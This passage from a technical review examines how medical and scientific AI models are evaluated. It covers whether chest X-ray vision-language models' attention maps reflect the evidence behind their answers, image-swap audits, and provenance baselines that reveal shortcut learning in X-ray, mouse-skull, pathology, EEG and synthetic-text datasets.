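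The abstract also states that overlap with the true region never beats shifted or random controls. That is correct for the PadChest boxes but not for the CheXlocalize outlines. For all three MedGemma versions, the share of attention inside the outline was 0.043 to 0.066 higher than with shuffled maps. One version had a hit rate of 21.0% in the pointing game, 12.0 points above shuffled maps. The classifier control had a higher hit rate (37.5%), but its advantage over shuffled maps was almost the same (12.5 points). Measured by average precision, which is higher when a map ranks pixels inside the outline above those outside it, MedGemma's advantage over shuffled maps was larger than the classifier's (0.107 against 0.074).

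Other readouts failed almost completely. Qwen3-VL's attention never peaked inside an outline, and LLaVA-RAD's did so in 0.2% of cases. Attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, peaked inside an outline in 0.3% of cases for MedGemma. Without rollout, MedGemma's attention maps matched the outlines about as well as an ordinary classifier's heat map did.

The third test was an intervention. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell:

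$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{covered}},$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours one answer and $r,c$ is the position of the patch. The 256 values form a map of which patches affected the answer. If attention is a faithful readout, it should rank the patches in a similar order. The table gives the rank correlation between the two maps on PadChest, and the share of each map that falls inside the radiologist's box. Qwen3-VL had a coarser grid of 64 patches.

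| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, as released | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is not evidence in favor of its attention map. The model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so the image had almost no effect on its answers for the attention map to match.

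The MedGemma rows suggest a fault in the readout. The patches that affected the answer fell inside the box more often than the attention did, so judging MedGemma by its attention would underestimate its reliance on the marked evidence. Judging Qwen3-VL the same way would overestimate its reliance, because a fifth of its attention lay in the box but hardly any of the effect on the answer did.

But the correlations are weak, and on VinDr-CXR those for MedGemma were slightly positive (0.053 to 0.061), so it is safer to call attention and effect unrelated than opposed. The intervention may also be too small to measure much, because one patch covers 0.4% of the X-ray and an enlarged heart stays visible without it. If most of the 256 values are noise, even a perfect readout will correlate poorly with them. The same correlation for the two classifiers would have shown whether a good map scores well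 on this test, but the published correlations cover only the language models.

A further test revealed the X-ray bit by bit in the heat map's order and tracked the model's output. For one classifier, this order beat a random one by 0.024 in area under the curve. Sadanandan and Behzadan count this as a real effect, but they call the language models' effects, which were at most 0.024 in size, uniformly small. The classifier's result was statistically clear, but the difference is not large.

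Their warning against judging these models by looking at heat maps stands, since the same kind of map could understate one model's use of the evidence and overstate another's. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compares eleven existing methods on X-ray collections that include VinDr-CXR, and none was consistently faithful. Grad-CAM, the best method in the CheXlocalize study, did poorly on vision-language models. The paper also presents a new method that doesn't use the model's internal signals. It did considerably better, so newer methods may be more reliable.

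### Why CheXagent passes on one collection and fails on another

CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays, does not expose its attention to the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested it without a heat map. They covered the radiologist's box, then a random region of the same size, and compared the effects on the model's margin. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box had the larger effect, by 0.568 with a grey patch and 0.692 with a blur. Since the difference was larger with the blur, the model was probably not just reacting to a grey rectangle. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero.

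They suggest that CheXagent relies on the marked region only where the annotation style matches what it learned, and they describe VinDr-CXR as similar to its training data. Annotators must decide, for example, how tightly to draw a box and whether to mark each patch of disease separately. If PadChest's boxes miss part of the evidence, a model can answer from the part outside them and fail the test without having relied on anything improper.

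The experiment does not rule out other explanations. CheXagent may read X-rays from PadChest's hospital less well, or the two collections may cover different findings. "Similar to its training data" could also mean that CheXagent trained on VinDr-CXR's own boxes. If so, the boxes are not held out for this model, and its success partly shows that it learned where those annotators draw. Either way, passing on one collection does not establish that a model relies on the right region in general.

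### Swapping the patient's X-ray

Researchers can also test a model's use of the image without boxes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* describes an audit that keeps the question fixed and replaces the X-ray with another patient's. In a same-label swap, both patients have the finding or both lack it, while in an opposite-label swap, only one has it. A model that recognises pneumonia should keep its answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap.

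The audit covered eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five systems were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a simple classifier that received only the image. Of the questions, 452 were about X-rays with a box from MS-CXR, and 1,400 were about other X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the collection that includes MS-CXR. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

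Let $s$ be the share of a system's correct answers that change in the same-label swap, and $o$ the share that change in the opposite-label swap. The researchers use the difference $o - s$. After a same-label swap the unchanged answers are correct for the new X-ray, and after an opposite-label swap the changed answers are. Each question contributes one new X-ray with the finding and one without, so

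$$o - s = (1 - s) + o - 1 = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the shares of correct answers on the new X-rays with and without the finding. A system that gives every X-ray the same answer therefore scores 0, however well that answer suits the benchmark.

The table shows the share of correct answers that changed under each swap. Its last two columns give the results of covering part of the X-ray, for the 452 questions with a box.

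| System | Same-label swap | Opposite-label swap | Marked region covered | Equal region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 40.0% (25 answers) | 48.0% (25 answers) |
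| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first four systems used the image, but they kept about half their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so its answers didn't follow the finding. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. The systems fell into the same groups on a second set of 1,380 questions about X-rays from another hospital.

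Even when the model's answer changes with the label, the disease itself may not be the cause. The swapped X-rays come from different patients, so tubes, other findings and traces of the scanner or hospital may change too.

Replacing the X-ray with another image is more informative than removing it. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that use the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy then depended only on how many questions had "no" as the right answer. When given the cat photograph, Gemma mostly refused to answer, with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

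### Why boxed X-rays inflate accuracy

Radiologists can draw boxes only around findings that are present, so always answering yes would have scored 100% on the 452 questions with a box. MedGemma-27B got 91.8% of them right without receiving the images. On the questions that both models answered, it scored 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, which did receive the images. On the 1,400 questions with a mixture of answers, MedGemma-27B, again without images, scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% that always answering no would have scored.

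The annotated X-rays are all positive cases, so a model that tends to say yes scores higher on them. This affects any check that reports accuracy on annotated X-rays alongside an overlap score. The audit therefore compares systems on 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the image. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on yes questions and the accuracy on no questions, so guessing scores 50%. Gemma-4-26B, the best of the vision-language models, scored 63.4% and beat the text-only model by 10.4 points on the questions they shared.

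### Covering the region that a radiologist marked

All four models changed more answers when the researchers blacked out the marked region than when they blacked out a region of the same size elsewhere. The difference was close to 20 points for Gemma and MedGemma and about 4 points for Qwen3-VL and the image-only classifier. They therefore all rely on the marked region to some extent.

The position of the control rectangle affects the result. In the table, it covers a comparable place, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. The researchers also tried the farthest corner of the X-ray, which made the models look better. Gemma's difference rose from 19.8 to 27.0 points, and MedGemma's from 18.2 to 27.9. A corner is an easy control because it seldom contains anything a model needs. The mirrored position can make models look worse, because the rectangle may hide real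 evidence if disease affects both lungs.

A low figure does not necessarily mean that a model ignores the image. The image-only classifier has nothing else to use, and it followed the label better than any other system in the swaps, but covering the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. Evidence outside the box must have been enough for most of the others. That evidence could be a legitimate sign of disease elsewhere in the chest or a shortcut.

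Confidence did not identify the answers that depended on the marked region either. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82.3% on correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 93.5% on those that stayed the same. Some of this gap is expected, because answers that the model only slightly favours are easier to change.

### Radiologists under the same test

Two radiologists also took the covering test, for comparison with the systems. They read the altered X-rays for 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, and got 86.0% and 82.0% right. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

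When a black rectangle covered the marked region, one radiologist changed 38.4% of previously correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that use the image fell in between, at 20.5% to 27.7%. A model that keeps most of its answers when the box is covered is therefore not behaving unlike a radiologist. The researchers had asked the readers to judge from the rest of the image if necessary, and the two readers evidently differed in how much they could infer from it. (The readers also saw the X-rays at a higher resolution than the models did.)

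A separate set of 80 cases shows again why a test of accuracy should include negative cases. The finding was present in all 80, and the researchers had deliberately included many that models got wrong. The majority answer of three radiologists was right in 76.3% of the cases, compared with 83.8% for the text-only model and 100% for LLaVA-Med, which always outputs yes.

Two radiologists also checked a sample of 120 boxes, 15 for each finding. They rated a box accurate if it covered the main location of the finding. One accepted 58 boxes and the other 47, but only 40 were accepted by both. A rejected box may still cover part of the finding. The audit treated each box as a separate case, even when an X-ray had several boxes for the same finding.

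The quality of the boxes varied greatly between findings:

| Finding | Accepted by the first rater | Accepted by the second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Air around the lung | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Pneumonia | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Consolidation | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

MedGemma's best result was for edema, where covering the box changed 69.7% of its correct answers. But the raters accepted almost none of the edema boxes, and covering a comparable region elsewhere also changed many of the answers. Edema often spreads through both lungs, so both rectangles probably hid some of it. The results for an enlarged heart are more trustworthy because both raters accepted every box. Covering the heart changed 48.0% of Gemma's correct answers and 35.1% of MedGemma's, but only 3.0% of Qwen3-VL's.

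The radiologists also changed more of their answers when the covered boxes were accurate. On cases where one of the two readers had rated the box accurate, that reader changed 62.2% of correct answers when it was covered, up from 38.4% on all cases with a box. The other reader's figure rose from 13.3% to 24.4%. The three vision-language models ranged from 18.9% to 35.9% on the cases with accurate boxes, compared with 20.5% to 27.7% on all cases with a box, so at least one model rose by eight points or more and at least one fell slightly. Poor boxes can hide a person's reliance on the right region, and perhaps some models' reliance too. The comparison rests on at most 50 cases.

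### The right region with the wrong answer

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) give a much more favourable account of their own model in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. The company Harrison.ai built the model to draft radiology reports. On MS-CXR, the region the model attended to fell within the radiologist's box in 90.2% of cases, although only 61.2% of its answers were correct. On a collection of bone fractures, the region fell within the box less often (78.7%), but more of the answers were correct (90.2%). They interpret the chest result as evidence of genuine visual grounding, meaning that the model attends to the right place even when its answer is wrong. They compare these cases to errors of judgement rather than of search, a distinction taken from studies of radiologists' eye movements.

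They also argue that intersection over union is the wrong measure for an attention map, because a model can attend to the right part of the lung without tracing the edge of the disease. They count hits instead. The CheXlocalize results support this part of the argument, since radiologists often disagreed about borders.

A hit rate is still an overlap score, so it also needs a chance baseline. Chest X-rays are far more alike than photographs are. The heart, for example, is in nearly the same place in every frontal view. A model that highlighted the heart's usual position whenever the question mentioned an enlarged heart would hit almost every box for that finding without using the image. Mall and colleagues point out that their maps highlight different regions when the question is about a collapsed lung than when it is about broken ribs, but maps based only on the words of the question would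 do the same.

A suitable baseline would overlay each map with boxes from other patients who have the same finding. If those boxes also had a hit rate near 90%, the result would reflect typical anatomy more than the individual patient. The technical report gives no chance baseline. It also doesn't specify how large the attended region may be, which affects how easily it can fall within a box.

One of its examples does suggest that the maps respond to the image, though it is only a single picture. The developers generated a fake X-ray of a chest with an apple in it. The model mistook the apple for a breast implant, and its map highlighted the apple, which the model would not have predicted from typical anatomy.

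In the sample above, two radiologists accepted fewer than half of the MS-CXR boxes as covering the main location of the finding. The sample had equal numbers for each finding, so the share in the whole collection may differ. A hit on a box that misses much of the disease is weak evidence that the model found the disease.

Even if every hit is real, the published figures limit what a hit can tell a doctor about the answer. The model was wrong in 38.8% of cases and missed the box in 9.8%. If it was wrong in every case where it missed, then it hit the box and was wrong in the remaining 29.0%. If it was right whenever it missed, it hit the box and was wrong in all 38.8%. The share of wrong answers among the hits is therefore between

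$$\frac{29.0}{90.2} \approx 32\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{38.8}{90.2} \approx 43\%.$$

When the map is on the right spot, the risk that the model's answer is wrong falls from 39% to 32% at best, so a doctor should still expect roughly a third or more of those answers to be wrong.

A correct region with a wrong answer also has two possible explanations. The model may have used the region but misinterpreted it, as the developers believe, or the map may highlight the usual place for the finding while the answer comes from something else. Qwen3-VL's results on PadChest show that a model's attention can differ from what influences its answer. A fifth of its attention lay in the box, but only 3.1% of the effect on its answer came from there.

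Mall and colleagues did intervene on the model's internal features. They identified features that correspond to findings, and subtracting one made the model less likely to name that finding. This shows that the features influence the wording of the answer, but not that the highlighted part of the X-ray does. To test that, they would need to cover the highlighted region and, separately, a region of equal size in a comparable place, on X-rays with and without the finding. If covering either region changed the answer equally often, the 90.2% would describe the maps but not the evidence behind the answers.

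## Records of where the data came from

With a provenance record, a researcher can test a model without a heat map or an outline by predicting the answer from the source alone, for example from the name of the hospital, and comparing the result with the model's. If both do equally well, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it learned the subject, because recognising the source would have been enough. The score from the source alone is a provenance baseline, which is often much harder to beat than guessing.

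A tie doesn't prove that the model used the source, since a model can reach the same accuracy in another way. Showing that it used the source requires further checks.

### The hospital as a diagnosis

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had the label "pneumonia", and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. About 91% of the pneumonia cases but 20% of the other X-rays therefore came from Mount Sinai. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, gives an area under the curve of 0.861. Their network reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones when tested on each separately, where knowing the source doesn't help.

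They then trained networks on sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia appeared in 5% of the X-rays from each, the area under the curve was 0.739 on new X-rays from these hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When it appeared in 9.9% of those from Mount Sinai and 0.1% of those from NIH, the area under the curve rose to 0.899 on the first two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two.

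Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, provide software for the same kind of experiment on text classifiers. They express the link between source and label as a ratio,

$$\alpha = \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{source 1})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{source 2})},$$

which is about 28 for pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH. The software draws training and test sets with different ratios. If the overall share of positive cases stays fixed, a classifier that ignores the source should do about equally well at every ratio.

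In the data behind many early COVID-19 detectors, an X-ray's source completely determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset, with positive X-rays from publication figures and websites and negative ones from NIH. Their networks lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predictions more than swapping random patches did. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good score at a new hospital may not be enough to rule out shortcuts, because some, such as the patient's position, can work there too.

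### Mouse skulls from 23 studies

MusMorph, a public collection, pools mouse scans from independent genetic studies. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, started from its 5,814 three-dimensional scans of adult skulls, which come from 23 studies. They trained one network to separate mutant mice from controls and another to assign each mutant to one of 16 gene labels. Both networks received only the scans.

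Both networks performed well by the usual standards. The first had an accuracy of 0.872 on 422 test mice, half of them mutants, and the second, the gene network, had an accuracy of 0.848 on 132 test mutants. Of the gene network's 20 errors, six confused members of one gene family, the Sprouty genes, and five confused labels connected with a single regulatory region of DNA. On its own, this pattern of errors would have suggested that the network had learned which mutations have similar effects on the skull.

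But a classifier given only the name of the study separated mutants from controls with an accuracy of 0.874. Most of the controls came from four surveys of natural variation between mouse strains, which contain no mutants. The rule "control if the mouse comes from a strain survey, otherwise mutant" correctly classifies 369 of the 422 test mice, one more than the network does.

The network's errors are stronger evidence than the tie. A network that recognised mutant skulls should do about equally well on controls from any study. This one misclassified 4% of the controls from strain surveys as mutants (7 of 158), but 68% of the controls from studies that also contributed mutants (36 of 53). In most of these cases it gave "mutant" a probability above 0.99. The area under the curve was 0.729 for the 216 test mice from studies with both mutants and controls in the test set, and 0.992 for the remaining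 mice, whose labels follow from the study alone.

For the gene labels, the baseline used six recorded fields, including study, strain and sex, and reached 0.720. The network's 0.848 is clearly higher, so it found something in the scans that these fields don't contain. The study alone still accounts for most of what there is to predict. Uncertainty about the label, in bits, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. It was 3.86 bits before the study was known and 1.21 bits afterwards, so the study removes

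$$1 - \frac{1.21}{3.86} \approx 69\%$$

of the uncertainty.

A simpler explanation for the biological pattern in the errors is that the network recognised only each mouse's study and strain. In 18 of the 20 errors, it chose another label from the same study and strain. Random errors would have done so about twice, because only 8 of the 120 possible pairs of labels share both. Laboratories tend to study related genes together, and all three Sprouty genes came from one study, so a network that recognised only the study and strain would also confuse those genes with one another.

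A different model would probably not have helped. Schuler and Schuler also trained a conventional classifier on the coordinates of 94 anatomical points on each skull. It scored 0.829 overall at distinguishing mutants from controls, but close to chance on the studies that contained both.

### The six diagnostics

Schuler and Schuler turn this audit into six checks. All of them use only provenance records and the predictions that an ordinary evaluation already produces:

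| Check | What it needs | Result for the mouse skulls |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each label occurs in each source | Labels and provenance records, but no model | Every gene label comes from a single study |
| Predict the label from provenance alone | The same records and a simple classifier | 0.874 against the network's 0.872 for mutants and controls; 0.720 against 0.848 for genes |
| Evaluate the model within each source | The model's predictions, and sources with more than one label | Gene accuracy of 0.50 to 0.85 within study and strain, against 0.48 to 0.54 for always choosing the commonest label |
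| Measure how much probability, and how many errors, stay within the sample's own source | The predicted probability of every label | 98.8% of the probability stayed within the study, and 2 of 20 errors left it |
| Compare the errors with the labels available in the same source | The individual errors and a list of each source's labels | 18 of 20 errors fell within study and strain |
| Compare the pattern of errors in two sets of data | Predictions for both validation and test data | The network mostly missed *Spry4* in the test data and *Spry2* in the validation data |

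The first three also work when a model predicts a quantity, such as age, but the last three need categories. Schuler and Schuler acknowledge that none of them is new by itself, and they set no threshold for how much confounding is too much.

The fourth is easy to over-interpret. A perfect gene classifier would also place all its probability on labels from the right study, because the right label is always among them. The sixth can rule out an explanation of why *Spry4* resembles its relatives, but agreement between the two sets would not have counted as replication, because both come from the same studies.

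### Why nested labels leave the question open

Suppose mice with a mutation in gene A come only from study 1, and mice with a mutation in gene B only from study 2. One network predicts the mutation from the shape of the skull, and another from some trace of the study, such as the brightness of the scans. They would disagree about a mouse with mutation A from study 2, but the collection contains no such mouse. They give the same answer for every mouse in the collection, so no test score can distinguish them.

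Labels that occur in only one source are nested within it. Six of the 16 gene labels are each the only label in their study, like A and B. The network classified every test mouse from those six studies correctly, but this doesn't show whether it learned the shape of their skulls.

The standard remedies fail here too. Holding out study 1 for testing would leave the network with no examples of gene A to learn from. Shuffling the labels within a study can expose reliance on the source, but only if the study has at least two labels. Settling the question would require new data, such as data on mice with mutation A from a second laboratory.

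The other ten labels come from two studies that each contributed several, which allows some comparisons within a study. In these comparisons, the network mostly did better than always choosing the most common label, but the samples were small. For one pair of genes, *Isl1* and *Msx1*, it did no better than chance.

### Matched mice and missing records

Some studies include both mutants and controls, so Schuler and Schuler could build a fairer test for these two groups. They selected 924 mice from seven studies, with as many mutants as controls for every combination of study, strain, life phase and sex. A classifier given only these fields scored exactly at chance.

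They retrained the network on the matched mice three times. Its area under the curve, averaged over groups of mice from the same study, strain and life phase, was 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the best classifier based on anatomical points. In two of the three runs, the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. When they held out each study in turn for testing, the network's average fell to between 0.63 and 0.65.

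One study shows why a real signal can fail to transfer. Mice with mutations in the gene *Shh* had larger skulls than their controls, while in the other studies the mutants were smaller or about the same size. The network distinguished the *Shh* mutants from their controls well when it had trained on some mice from that study, but did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, when it had trained only on the other studies.

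Matching works only for recorded variables. The MusMorph scans came from three scanners, but the records do not include the scanner, litter, scanning session or batch. If a laboratory scanned its mutants in March and its controls in June, matching on study, strain, life phase and sex would not remove that difference.

This affects how to interpret the network's small lead. The scans were not corrected for differences in brightness between scanners, and the network received the brightness values, while the other classifiers received only coordinates. Its lead could come from anatomical details that the 94 points miss, or from the scanner. Without records of the scanner and the session, the same doubt would apply to a more accurate network.

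### A Robustness Index for pathology models

A provenance baseline needs a label to predict, but some models have no single task. For example, a pathology foundation model converts a small patch of a microscope image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that others use to build classifiers for many diseases. Hospitals stain and scan tissue in different ways, and the embedding can reflect these differences.

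de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a measure that examines which patches have similar embeddings. For each patch $i$, they find the $k$ patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. They then count how many of these neighbours have the same cancer type, $T_i$, and how many come from the same medical centre, $C_i$. Over all $n$ patches, the Robustness Index is

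$$R_k = \frac{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n}{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}.$$

Above 1, cancer type has more influence than the centre on which patches are neighbours.

For example, a patch might have ten neighbours. Five match it in both cancer type and centre, one only in cancer type, three only in centre, and one in neither. Six neighbours share the cancer type and eight share the centre, so the index is $6/8 = 0.75$.

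They used 50 neighbours and 2,000 patches, covering five cancer types from five centres. They also fitted a simple linear classifier to each model's embeddings, once to predict the cancer type and once to predict the centre:

| Model | Robustness Index | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
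| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| H-optimus-0 | below 1 | 76.7% | 94.8% |
| Prov-GigaPath | below 1 | 71.1% | 93.4% |
| Hibou-B | below 1 | 68.9% | 93.3% |
| EXAONEPath | below 1 | 80.8% | 98.7% |

Every model's embeddings revealed the centre more accurately than the cancer type, and only Virchow2 had an index above 1. The three models that were most accurate for cancer type were also the most accurate for the centre. De Jong and colleagues ask whether some of these models' success with cancer types therefore depends on the centre.

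The index is hard to interpret without an accuracy reported alongside it. Two random patches in this dataset have the same cancer type 21% of the time and come from the same centre 21% of the time, so an embedding with no information would have an index of about 1, higher than that of nine of the ten models.

### PathoROB and attempts to remove the centre

PathoROB, a later benchmark, extends the idea to 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres in three collections. It also uses a different formula, which leaves out neighbours that match in both respects or in neither. In the form given by *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it is

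$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS},$$

where $SO$ counts neighbours with the same class from another centre, and $OS$ counts neighbours with another class from the same centre. The patch in the example has one of the former and three of the latter, so its score is $1/(1+3) = 0.25$ instead of 0.75. For the same neighbours, the older index is above 1 exactly when the newer one is above 0.5, so nobody should compare the two numbers directly. Twenty models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB, according to a summary by Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*.

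Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026) that further training raised the scores of all ten models they tried, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved most, from 0.47 to 0.81. Much of its gain came from a collection of lymph-node images from five Dutch centres, where its score rose from 0.02 to 0.70. The further training had not included any of these centres.

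Performance on other tasks mostly improved when the model lost the traces of the centre. The paper's headline improvement of 43% is the average fall in a sum of leaderboard ranks. The scores themselves rose much less. The average on a set of 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks went from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation with measured gene activity went from 0.398 to 0.411.

The preprint had no methods section as of September 2026, so others can't easily check how the method works. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that PathoROB does not directly measure whether a classifier for a particular task, such as predicting survival, would stay accurate at a new hospital.

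*Contrastive fine-tuning* describes an open alternative called SPECTRA. Its training images show the same pieces of tissue under different stains and scanners. At each step, the model receives a small image made with one combination of stain and scanner, and learns to pick out the same spot among 900 images that all share another combination, so neither stain nor scanner helps to identify the right image. The method raised the PathoROB scores of seven models, six of them to between 0.89 and 0.91.

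However, the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. Its records of medical centres are therefore no longer held out for these models, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. Other results are better evidence because they played no part in that choice. On stains or scanners excluded from training, the share of correct matches across scanners rose to at least 99% for every model, from between 75% and 98%. Average performance in predicting gene activity and in classifying whole slides also rose for all seven models.

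### Detectable information and used information

The main objection to all these measures of embeddings is that a classifier may not use all the information an embedding contains. For example, it may ignore the hospital even when the hospital can be identified perfectly from the embedding.

Ebbert and Della Corte, for example, tested seven models on prostate cancer grading. They measured how accurately each model's embeddings identified which of nine slides a patch came from, and how accurately a classifier graded patches from a slide it had not trained on. HistoEncoder had the highest accuracy both in identifying the slide (90.3%) and in grading patches from new slides (59.7%). Virchow2, the most robust model in the table above, was less accurate at both (81.0% and 47.2%). The comparison is limited because there were only nine slides and HistoEncoder had the advantage of training on prostate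 tissue. But it shows that embeddings can contain more information about the source slide and still support better grading on new slides. The portraits in the OSCAR study are reason for similar caution, because gender was almost as easy to read from a network that barely relied on it as from one that relied on it heavily.

de Jong and colleagues do have some evidence of use. They classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. For breast and colon cancer, a fifth of these should come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This establishes that a nearest-neighbour classifier relies on the centre. Such a classifier compares whole embeddings, however, while a linear classifier can give little weight to the parts that reveal the centre. They found that linear classifiers also tended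 to fail on the patches where the centre had misled the nearest-neighbour method, but some of those patches may simply be hard to classify.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured presence and use separately for ordinary photographs. They linked each object category to one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied the strength of the link in the training data. To measure use, they compared accuracy when a test photograph had the same setting as the examples of its own category with accuracy when it had the same setting as the examples of all other categories. Strengthening the link made the setting easier to read from the embeddings and made it interfere more with recognition. In a second experiment, with camera settings such as aperture and exposure, a stronger link again increased the interference, but how easily the settings could be read followed no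 clear pattern. Presence and use often rise together, but one is not a reliable measure of the other.

### A planted shortcut in brain recordings

In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in training data to test whether a classifier would use it. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp relative to a reference, and software can convert a recording from one reference to another without changing anything about the patient. The team converted every recording to three references and fitted two simple classifiers to the same model's embeddings. One reference was associated with abnormal recordings in the exposed classifier's training data, while the reference was unrelated to the diagnosis in the control classifier's.

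They then gave different weights to the same test recordings, so that the planted link either held ("aligned") or ran the other way ("reversed"). With $A$ for the area under the curve, the extra dependence of the exposed classifier is

$$G = (A_{\text{aligned}} - A_{\text{reversed}})_{\text{exposed}} - (A_{\text{aligned}} - A_{\text{reversed}})_{\text{control}}.$$

For example, if the exposed classifier fell from 0.85 to 0.62 and the control from 0.78 to 0.77, $G$ would be $0.23 - 0.01 = 0.22$. Subtracting the control's loss removes any difficulty unrelated to the planted link.

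The measured values were 0.197 and 0.225 for two ways of training the embedding model. Changing only the reference of a recording reversed the exposed classifier's answer in 44.5% of cases and the control's in 13.8%. Both classifiers received identical embeddings, so both could detect the reference equally well, but only the exposed classifier relied on it heavily.

Mussabayeva and colleagues then removed the part of the embeddings that differed most consistently between references. This reduced $G$ almost to zero and hardly changed performance under ordinary conditions. Removing random parts of the same size had no such effect.

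The results were less tidy with real provenance records. One comparison used heart recordings from two devices at one site, where 82% of the recordings from one device were normal but only 29% from the other. Embeddings from a model called ECGFounder revealed the device more accurately than those from CLEF-Small, with an area under the curve of 0.96 against 0.90. But the classifier built on ECGFounder depended on the device less ($G$ of 0.023 against 0.060). Ranking the two models by how well their embeddings revealed the device would therefore have given the wrong order for how much their classifiers depended on it.

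Removing the device's trace from ECGFounder eliminated 91% of the dependence with little loss of ordinary performance. Removing it from CLEF-Small eliminated 63% but lowered ordinary performance by 0.039, well over the 0.01 limit the researchers had set beforehand, so they rejected the remedy. The trace evidently also contained useful information about the heart.

The device is also a proxy for other variables. A classifier based only on the patient's age, sex and year of recording had a $G$ of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's. Much of the dependence may therefore reflect which patients each device recorded more than how the device affects the signal.

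This method doesn't work for the mouse study's gene labels. Reversing the link between source and label requires some samples of every label from every source, and each gene label in MusMorph occurs in only one study.

### The origin of answers in synthetic training data

Pieces of text can also differ in where they came from. GooseReason-0.7M contains 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. Each question uses a real document with a passage hidden. The right option is the original passage, and a language model wrote the plausible wrong ones. A model in training could therefore learn to choose the option that reads like original text without working out the answer.

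In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) first tested whether a classifier could detect the difference from five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its area under the curve was 0.562, a little above chance. For questions about code it was 0.416, below chance. Xin examined ten of these questions, and every wrong option was a copy of the right one with a single change, such as "<" in place of ">".

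To test whether a model learns to use the difference in origin, Xin trained one copy of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original questions and a second copy on a version in which another model had reworded every option, or restyled it if it was code. Both copies then answered reworded test questions, with and without one wrong option restored to its original wording. If the first copy had learned to go by the origin of the text, the restored option should have misled it more than it misled the second. Restoring the option lowered the first copy's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and the second's by 2.7, so there was no sign that training on the original questions had taught the model to use the difference.

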